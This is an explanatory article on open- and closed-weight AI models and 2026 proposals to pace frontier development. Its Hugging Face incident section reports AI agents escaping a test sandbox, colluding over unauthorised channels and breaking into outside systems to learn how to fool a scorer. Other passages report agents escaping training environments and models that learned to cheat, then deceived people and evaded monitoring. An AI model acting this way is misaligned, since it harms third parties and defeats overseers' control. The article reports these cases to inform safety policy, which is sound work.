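# Open and closed AI models in the debate over slowing frontier development and competing with China

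## Open and closed AI models, and how the 2026 dispute began

Some AI developers keep their models on computers they control and sell access over the internet, while others publish their models as files that anyone can download. The American companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, mostly sell access, and the leading Chinese developers mostly publish their models. In 2026 this difference became part of a debate over whether to slow development of the most capable models. The heads of several American companies called for a slowdown for safety reasons. Critics in the United States and China replied that a slowdown would protect those companies' business and that the rules needed to enforce it would burden their Chinese rivals most.

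### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

A trained model consists mostly of its weights, or parameters, which are numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a leading model, but copying the resulting file costs almost nothing by comparison.

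Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The weights of a closed model stay with the developer, and everybody else uses the model by sending requests to the developer's service or to a host the developer has licensed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several grades of closed access. People can reach some models only through an application, such as the image generator Midjourney. Other models take requests from customers' software, and a few developers let customers adjust a model by further training. In each case, the request passes through machines where the developer or its licensee can log it, refuse it, or cut the customer off.

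The developer can also fix a fault for all users at once, or withdraw the model. When a US export-control order in June 2026 barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, the company disabled both for all customers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). For one of the two, Fable 5, Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days so it can look for attempts to get around the safeguards.

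None of this is possible with published weights. Sites that host models can take one down, which Bengio and colleagues note is a real barrier to casual misuse, but anyone who already has a copy can keep it and pass it on. A developer that discovers a flaw can release a corrected version but cannot make people install it. Users can also train the model further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning. This works equally well for adapting a model to a minority language and for removing its refusals to help with harmful requests. Developers have looked for ways to make harmful fine-tuning harder. Removing dangerous material from the training data seems to help most. In research that Bengio and colleagues cite, it prevented harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove useful abilities. Nobody knows how well such measures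 work against determined attackers in the real world.

The same loss of control also has benefits. A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending sensitive data to an outside company. A university can study and adapt a model it could never have afforded to train, and many more people can look for the model's faults. How much danger a release adds depends on what people could already obtain. Bengio and colleagues call this added danger "marginal risk" and warn that a series of small increases can add up to a large one.

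The two camps hardly differ on the basic facts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that open-weight models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because nobody can revoke or update the weights after release, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). In *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter defending such models, the chipmaker Nvidia and its co-signatories acknowledge that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that because attackers will use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

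Closed weights can also leak. A thief could strip out the safeguards, just as someone who downloads open weights can, and would have no reputation or customers to lose. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand attackers with the most resources.

Companies and journalists often call every downloadable model "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which sets standards for open-source licensing, uses the term more strictly. Its Open Source AI Definition requires a developer to publish the weights and the complete code for training and running the system, describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, and let anyone use, study, modify and share the result for any purpose. Most published models don't meet these requirements.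 Meta's Llama models, for example, come without their training code and under a restrictive licence. Moonshot AI calls Kimi K3 "open-source" (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*) and released it under a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. Someone who has only the weights can run and alter a model but has no direct record of what went into it, which matters when one developer accuses another of copying.

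### Compute, distillation and recursive self-improvement

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run models. It comes from specialised chips and the software and data centres needed to use them. A company with more compute can run more experiments, train larger models and serve more customers. Anyone who downloads an openly released model must supply the compute to run it, so the developer does not have to.

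Distillation means training one model, the "student", to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Developers use it widely and legitimately. It also works on a competitor's closed model, because the student needs only the teacher's answers, not its weights. American officials have accused Chinese companies of using distillation to copy from frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. The public sees only part of the frontier, since a company's strongest models may be unreleased.

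Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build a more capable successor, which then helps more with the next, so each round may go faster than the last. People apply the term to different degrees of automation. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, uses it for a process that developers have handed over entirely to AI, without meaningful human oversight. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says it has already begun and attributes a drastic acceleration since about the summer of 2026 mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He worries that capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. He proposes pacing, which means deliberately developing frontier capabilities more slowly than possible, without halting, so that safety work can keep up.

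### The Hugging Face incident

Amodei's other reason for pacing was a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, including many open-weight models. On 16 July the company announced that an intruder had used AI agents to break into part of its systems over a weekend. AI agents are models that carry out long series of actions on computers with little supervision. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with the models it offers to the public. It did not know who was responsible.

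Five days later OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the agents were its own. The company had been measuring how well several models, including a research model it never meant to release, could break into computers. It had reduced their safeguards to see how much they could do, and relied on isolation from the internet to contain the test. The agents got out, broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

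Many of the agents had been working on problems that may have no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly before the incident, and that these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves. The company was slow to recognise what was happening. One of its teams had noticed unauthorised messages between agents in late May, but those who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not grasp the significance of this. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July.

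OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. They spent six days at the company and obtained about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and reasoned. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

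METR also found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had initially supposed that they were after the test's solutions, but they had found a way to produce passing answers within hours. Their reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to check how they had arrived at those answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the effort gained them nothing.

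These findings have limits, most of which METR disclosed. The investigators focused on 7 to 13 July and did not examine the earlier warning signs, the later intrusion into OpenAI's systems or the company's remedies. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigators also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents they called "often-unreliable".

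OpenAI's follow-up work offers some support for seeing the break-in as only a modest reason to slow down. When the models took the same test with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT, their tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also found that the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. A sceptic could therefore blame one company's careless testing and ask for better testing instead of a slowdown. Amodei answers that similar, milder incidents have occurred across the industry, and that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. The second claim is a forecast, but Anthropic's own record supports the first. *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026) reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 past tests and found three occasions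 on which its model Claude had broken into a real company, two of which had not noticed.

OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" and slowed some of its work. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it had stopped one stage of training on its newest models for two weeks. It was still holding back its largest planned run of that kind while it tightened security and gathered evidence about the models' behaviour. OpenAI said it had also slowed down because of early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might cross the "Critical" capability threshold for cyberattacks in its safety rules. A capability threshold is a measured level of dangerous ability above which stricter rules apply.

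Defenders of open models took a different lesson from the same events. Hugging Face's security team had first tried to analyse the attack with other companies' paid, hosted frontier models. This required submitting large amounts of real attack data, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, which also kept the attack data and exposed credentials in-house. Hugging Face confirms this account first-hand but does not name the providers whose models refused; the description of those models as American comes from Cain. Hugging Face also wrote that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models, and advised having a capable model vetted and ready before an attack. OpenAI later gave the company access to its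 models through a programme for trusted security teams, which is how a closed developer can meet the same need.

### Chronology

- 9 June 2026: Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.
- 12 June: Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the US export-control order.
- 1 July: Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.
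- 11–13 July: OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
- 16 July: Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, as noted in Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).
- 21 July: OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible.
- 24 July: Nvidia and 24 other organisations published their letter in defence of open-weight models.
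- 27 July: Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights.
- 30 July: Anthropic reported the three break-ins by Claude.
- 4 August: The White House met AI companies about a voluntary 30-day government review of models before release, according to Cain.
- 18 August: OpenAI announced its training pause.
- 26 August: OpenAI and METR published their findings on the incident.
- 8 September: The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction.
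- 12 September: Amodei published his essay on pacing; Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed it within hours, as Mok recorded.
- Late September: OpenAI paused training a second time and cancelled a model's release, setbacks listed by Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*.
- By 29 October: OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Parrack.

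### The two questions in dispute

One question is whether the calls for pacing serve safety or business. Mok does not dismiss the executives' sincerity, but points to the large competitive, financial and political stakes behind their public positions. Critics suspect regulatory capture, in which regulation is shaped to serve the firms it governs, for example by raising their rivals' costs. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which can be read as removing an obstacle to caution or as admitting a commercial motive. Supporters of open weights have business interests too. None of the letter's first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, though the longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American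 AI Leadership* (2026) includes OpenAI, Google and Amazon, but not Anthropic.

The other question is whether the resulting rules would mainly affect Chinese open-weight developers. Publishers of open weights could not comply with a law that required them to monitor how people use a model, or to withdraw it if it proved dangerous, and Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. But such a law would also affect Meta and the French company Mistral, which publish weights too. A law about training and internal testing, the stage at which the July incident began, would affect the closed American developers first.

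## What American developers mean by pacing the frontier

Employees of the leading American companies called for pacing before their chief executives did. In July 2026, 1,134 staff at companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter on the subject. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) lists the letter among the calls that OpenAI's later proposal builds on. The letter could not commit the signatories' employers, but by the end of November the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had published their own plans, and six companies had signed a safety accord at the White House.

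These plans use similar language for rather different things. Amodei wants to control how fast capabilities grow. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to agree how far capabilities may go before safeguards catch up. The White House accord calls for controls and audits but sets no limit on the speed of development. The word "pacing" therefore doesn't make clear what a plan would do. Mowshowitz (2026) opens *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* by asking what it means to pace the frontier and which concrete steps it requires.

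### Amodei's three steps

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm it. Aligning a model means getting it to behave as its developers intend. He expects progress would still seem fast.

His two reasons are recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face incident. Based on the incident, he worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars but gives no probability for the scenario.

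Amodei rejected earlier calls for a pause, including a 2023 open letter, because he saw no good use for the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI. He thinks current models are capable enough, and go wrong in enough interesting ways, to teach researchers a great deal. He also thinks one or two more years of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The public would also have longer to decide how it wants people to use the technology.

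This argument assumes that lessons from today's models will still apply to much more capable ones, an assumption Amodei thinks failed in 2023. It also assumes that companies would spend the time on safety. He accepts this second point and warns against letting pacing become an empty exercise.

He starts with embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would give a team from an outside organisation, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. The team would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and their training processes. METR's investigators reached OpenAI only after the July break-in was over, whereas an embedded team could have been there when the first warning signs appeared in May. It is impossible to know whether the team would have understood them any sooner.

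Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else, and by November it had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei asks competitors to follow and governments to require this access everywhere. He cites a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison fits the evaluators' daily access better than their authority, because bank supervisors have legal powers and a bank cannot send them away, while Anthropic's evaluators are there by invitation.

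Embedded evaluators come first in the plan because the rest depends on them. Without them, outsiders checking a company's promise to slow its training can see only what the company chooses to release or disclose. Amodei calls embedded evaluation the key to verifying any pacing commitment.

He then asks frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". No company can do this alone, and the proposal does not yet bind anyone. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. He is presumably referring to antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. A government could permit such an agreement or impose the limits itself.

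In the remaining step, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states as far as possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying that the other side complies. In his November restatement, Amodei names China as the partner and pairs the talks with continued export controls on chips. The plan covers Moonshot AI, Z.ai and the other Chinese developers of open-weight models only in this step, which is the one Anthropic can do least about. Amodei does not insist on the order of the steps and concedes that some may be much harder than others.

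### Five principles for a law, and two delays at Anthropic

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined possible legislation with five elements:

1. requirements to assess risks;
2. testing and auditing;
3. embedded evaluators with employee-like access;
4. a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement;
5. pacing of the frontier itself.

Anthropic has long supported risk assessments for models that companies release commercially. A rule limited to those models would have missed part of what happened in July, because OpenAI never meant to release one of the models involved. Embedded evaluators could see an unreleased model during training and testing. Requiring them by law would make Anthropic's voluntary commitment mandatory for both Anthropic and its competitors.

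The word "full" in the speed limit matters because a ban on all use of AI in building new models would stop practices that are now routine. According to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Amodei is concerned about the point at which humans are no longer involved in building new models. Pacing the frontier is a broader aim, since capabilities can also grow when a company buys more compute or its researchers have better ideas.

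Amodei wants these rules to be a minimum. He argues, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes, that states should remain free to go further than a federal law in most areas, so he opposes broad preemption, in which a federal law prevents states from making their own rules on the same subject. He also opposes a safe harbor, which would protect developers from liability if they met stated conditions. A company that complied with the new law would still have to pay for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. He would accept preemption for more ordinary matters such as content labelling, deepfakes and child safety, but for frontier models he would accept it only on the specific things that the federal law already deals with.

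Anthropic has meanwhile imposed two delays on itself. Landymore reports that the company postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large amount of text. Amodei said the main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, and that the decision was not a response to any specific security incident.

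The company will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. This barely changes the pace now, if each round of improvement takes several months. It would slow development much more in the situation Amodei fears, in which AI quickly produces better successors. If a round took one day, the wait would stretch it to 15, and however fast the models became, there could be no more than about 26 rounds in a year. The rule covers only new models, so older ones can continue helping with research during the wait.

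Mowshowitz has a more basic objection to the essay than the size of these delays. He thinks Amodei asserts, more than he argues, that good practice and moderate caution can make the risks of AI very small. If that claim is right, a delay of a few weeks to improve security may be a sensible precaution. If it is wrong, the plan's general principles are not enough to determine how much delay would be adequate.

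Mowshowitz also attacks what Amodei calls the "race to the top", the idea that a successful and careful company pushes its competitors to copy its safety practices. Amodei says, for example, that when job candidates turn down other companies and tell them they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies become much more interested in it. He admits that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", and because Amodei concedes that a company can exert some of the same influence from second place.

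### The White House Accord

The agreement most of the industry has signed is weaker than either of Amodei's essays. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had told federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the six company heads were Amodei, Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and xAI's Elon Musk.

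Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control. First, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and make sure its models do not break into computer systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company acts on them.

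A series of real incidents prompted the language about break-ins. By September, Anthropic had reported a fourth case of Claude entering an outside system without permission, and Meta had disclosed its own testing incident.

Amodei has described the accord as advocating steps similar to his embedded evaluators. This is a generous reading, because the accord calls for an outside check that an embedded team could carry out, but so could an auditor who visited once a year. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," and none of the four layers requires a company to slow down.

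The accord also creates no legal duties. Mascellino reports that Trump told reporters it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and left open whether to turn the measures into law later. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The accord's modest demands probably help explain why Anthropic signed the same document as Nvidia, which had published the letter defending open-weight models two months earlier.

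### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

OpenAI had called for coordination well before November. In an earlier post, which The Decoder quotes, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted joint action that could include "slowing frontier development when needed". The same post lists an automated AI researcher among the company's three main goals. Recursive self-improvement needs such a system, so OpenAI was calling for the option of a slowdown while building the technology most likely to require one. In September Altman urged the UN Security Council to have countries adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

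OpenAI published a more definite proposal on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman give human control of the future as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. They would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up this control.

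Constantin reports two principles. Companies would agree on limits on how capable AI can be relative to people, and could raise the limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

Under such a limit, a company could develop its models as fast as it liked until it reached the agreed level, and would then have to stop until its safeguards were ready. Pachocki has called this "a stopping point", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). By contrast, Amodei's speed limit might never require a company to stop, but it would slow the company even when nothing had gone wrong.

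Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. They point to September, when OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment, "at a real competitive cost". That pause shows that one company can stop by itself for a while, but not that several competitors would stop together. As Constantin notes, the two executives don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. They leave it to society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. The criticism of vagueness applies more strongly to their plan than to Amodei's, which at least names who would do the checking.

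### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI is more specific about how to measure capability. It suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A language model works through a text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Before each token it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose a test text has N tokens, and call the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N. Then

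perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) )

The quantity inside the outer brackets is the model's cross-entropy loss on the text, usually called its loss. Perplexity is therefore *e* raised to the power of the loss. The two rise and fall together, and lower is better for both. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats them as equivalent.

Suppose a model gave the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386, 0.223 and 0.916, which add up to 3.219. Dividing by four gives a loss of about 0.80 and a perplexity of about 2.24. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.24 equally likely tokens. If a better model gave the second token a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.25, its loss would be 0.63 and its perplexity 1.88.

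OpenAI has tracked this score since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief. Since GPT-3.5 it has used its own internal code as the test text, which it keeps out of the training data. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, as in the formula, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. This looks like a small change for such a large difference in ability, so a limit on the loss would have to be set to the second decimal place.

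Pachocki chose this measure because predicting text and compressing it are mathematically equivalent, and he regards most of modern AI as ways to use the intelligence that comes from training a better compressor. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Lorica observes that loss has also remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Publishing the figures gave OpenAI's competitors a clearer view of its position, which Pachocki accepted in the hope of a shared scientific basis for pacing. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Mowshowitz thanks OpenAI for sharing them and calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

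The score does not, however, directly measure AI's ability relative to people, which is what the Altman–Brockman limits concern. Somebody has to look at what the models do to connect a loss of 0.76 with solving open mathematical problems. Pachocki acknowledges a version of this problem. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties he raises: companies' scores are hard to compare, the score is not tied to tests that people can act on, it misses progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

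### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) shares the aim of avoiding recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He values loss as a research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

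The most serious is that loss does not register reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers train a model by rewarding successful outputs. This is where models learn much of their skill at writing code and solving scientific problems. Kaplan set OpenAI's published losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces the figures:

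| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The index is Anthropic's own, so outsiders cannot check the exact gaps.

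An estimate from outside the two companies supports the same conclusion. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight reasoning models whose pretrained versions had the same perplexity. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures general ability, rose over time about 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). The result hardly changed when Ivanov calculated perplexity on code, web text or other data. If closed models behave the same way, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, especially under a limit that left later training as the main way to improve. Anyone can measure perplexity when a model's pretrained weights are public, as Ivanov did, but for a closed model outsiders depend on the developer or an auditor it allows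 in.

Kaplan's next objection is that companies can change the number by how they organise training and format the test. A company subject to a limit would want its model to look worse than it is. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter "Z" could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity. This is because a single probability of zero makes the loss infinite. An auditor would notice this trick at once, but subtler ones are likely, and it may sometimes be unclear whether a company is cheating. For example, it might have a good technical reason to train a model to predict several tokens at a time. Checking would require competent auditors who could read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

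Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". A model trained for rewards can learn to get them in ways its developers did not intend. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) connects this risk with research Anthropic published in November 2025, in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring in other situations. The agents that broke into Hugging Face to find out how a test's scorer worked are another reason to take the worry seriously.

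Kaplan adds that nobody can compare the two companies' losses directly, because each company measures loss on its own code. Only the slopes of the curves are comparable. This looks like the easiest problem to solve. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily put together a shared test for all frontier companies.

Larsen and colleagues are more troubled by a problem they call overhang. If a limit applies only to the models a company trains, its researchers will keep finding better training methods and save them up. When the company breaks the limit, or everyone agrees to raise it, capabilities could jump most of the way to where they would have been without it. Thieves could also pass the unused methods to a company outside the agreement. Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, and they would extend the limit to research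 on pretraining methods. They also suspect that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still support OpenAI's proposal as it stands, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because a temporary delay would give people more time and companies could correct an imperfect standard after adopting it.

The two companies are closer than this exchange may suggest. Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so Kaplan's figures show that a limit on loss alone would fail, but OpenAI did not ask for one. Kaplan wants to combine measures of a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He offers to share data with OpenAI and other companies. Lorica likewise thinks the share of development work that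 AI does, and people's progress in monitoring it, deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. The companies differ more on enforcement. Kaplan includes embedded evaluators, while The Rupture Brief found no outside checks in either of OpenAI's essays.

### Whom each proposal covers

None of these proposals singles out open-weight models in its main provisions. They differ in which developers they cover, and most do not cover the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models.

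| Proposal | Whom it covers | Force | Open and closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: embedded evaluators | Anthropic now; all frontier companies if governments require it | Commitment by Anthropic, request to others | No distinction |
| Amodei: coordination among democracies | Frontier companies in democratic countries | Request | No distinction, but leaves out Chinese developers |
| Amodei: global coordination | Democratic and authoritarian governments | Request | No distinction; the only step that could reach Chinese developers |
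| Amodei: five legislative principles | Frontier developers subject to US law | Outline of a possible law | No distinction in the list of principles |
| Anthropic's six-week delay and 14-day wait | Anthropic | Voluntary | Affects one developer of closed models |
| White House Accord | The six companies that signed | Voluntary | No distinction; signatories include defenders of open weights |
| Altman and Brockman: capability limits | Companies that agree to them | Request | No distinction in the two principles |
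| Kaplan: several shared measures | Companies that agree to use them | Offer to collaborate | No distinction, though outsiders can test open weights more easily |

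## Why Chinese developers release open models, and how close they come to the frontier

Most of these plans leave out Chinese developers, who publish models that trail the best American ones by a few months. They do this with much less compute. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. The chip shortage is also one of the main reasons these companies give their models away.

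### How a developer gains from giving its model away

A developer needs chips to train its next model and to answer requests from users of its current one. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese start-ups with limited access to chips struggle to do both. A company that publishes its weights can leave some of the work of answering requests to cloud companies and large customers, who run the model on chips the developer could not have bought.

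In July, Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). A company with only a closed model would have had to find more chips or turn customers away. Moonshot had already promised to publish K3's weights by 27 July, after which other companies could run the model for customers Moonshot couldn't serve.

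Open weights also help Chinese developers win foreign customers who would not send their data to a server in Beijing but are willing to run K3 themselves. Webster notes, however, that running the most capable models at full capacity can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Smaller users will mostly pay a hosting company to run the model for them.

Moonshot earns nothing directly when somebody else runs K3. Its income comes from subscriptions and from customers who pay to send requests to its own service. It sold access to K3 for 11 days before publishing the weights, and to K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, for 12. Once the weights are public, any host with enough chips can offer much the same product, and competition between hosts pushes the price down towards the cost of running the model. The developer then has to rely on customers who want the original provider, or on having a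 better model ready soon. Webster writes only that open models may offer a path to revenue, alongside publicity and goodwill.

Releasing an open model can bring a start-up publicity, which helps it attract investors and staff. The Hangzhou company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with its open-weight reasoning model. Alibaba has a different reason to publish its Qwen models, because it also runs a large cloud business. People who build on Qwen may go on to rent computers from Alibaba.

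Releasing models openly also has a technical disadvantage. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects closed developers to pull ahead in areas where they can train models directly on user feedback. A developer whose model runs mostly on other people's machines sees little of that feedback. Lambert expects open models to do better in repetitive automated work, such as routine business processing, where buyers care more about price.

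Chinese companies have also continued to undercut one another on price, even as their models have grown past a trillion parameters, according to Minxiao Chang's *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (2026). Once one company offers a strong model for free, its rivals find it harder to charge for a weaker closed one.

The Chinese government benefits from this without having to pay for it directly. Webster notes that Chinese technology becomes part of everyday work in other countries, that the people who build on it may think better of China, and that cheap models put pressure on the high prices of American companies, whose government restricts China's access to chips. Williams (2026) warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American strategy of betting on frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative.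 Beijing could also gain leverage over foreign companies that come to depend on Chinese models, since it could cut off future versions.

How widely the models have spread is hard to measure. A download may be a one-time test or the basis of a product with millions of users, and a copy on a company's own machines leaves no public record. Lambert measures his prediction about automation by open models' share of the market for paid requests, which excludes private copies. Some of the other evidence is anecdotal. In *GLM-5.3* (2026), Lambert recalls regularly hearing from AI researchers who were still using Z.ai's GLM-5.2 weeks after its release, partly for its speed. Hugging Face's use of the same model during the July break-in is better documented, but it is only one case.

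### Kimi K3

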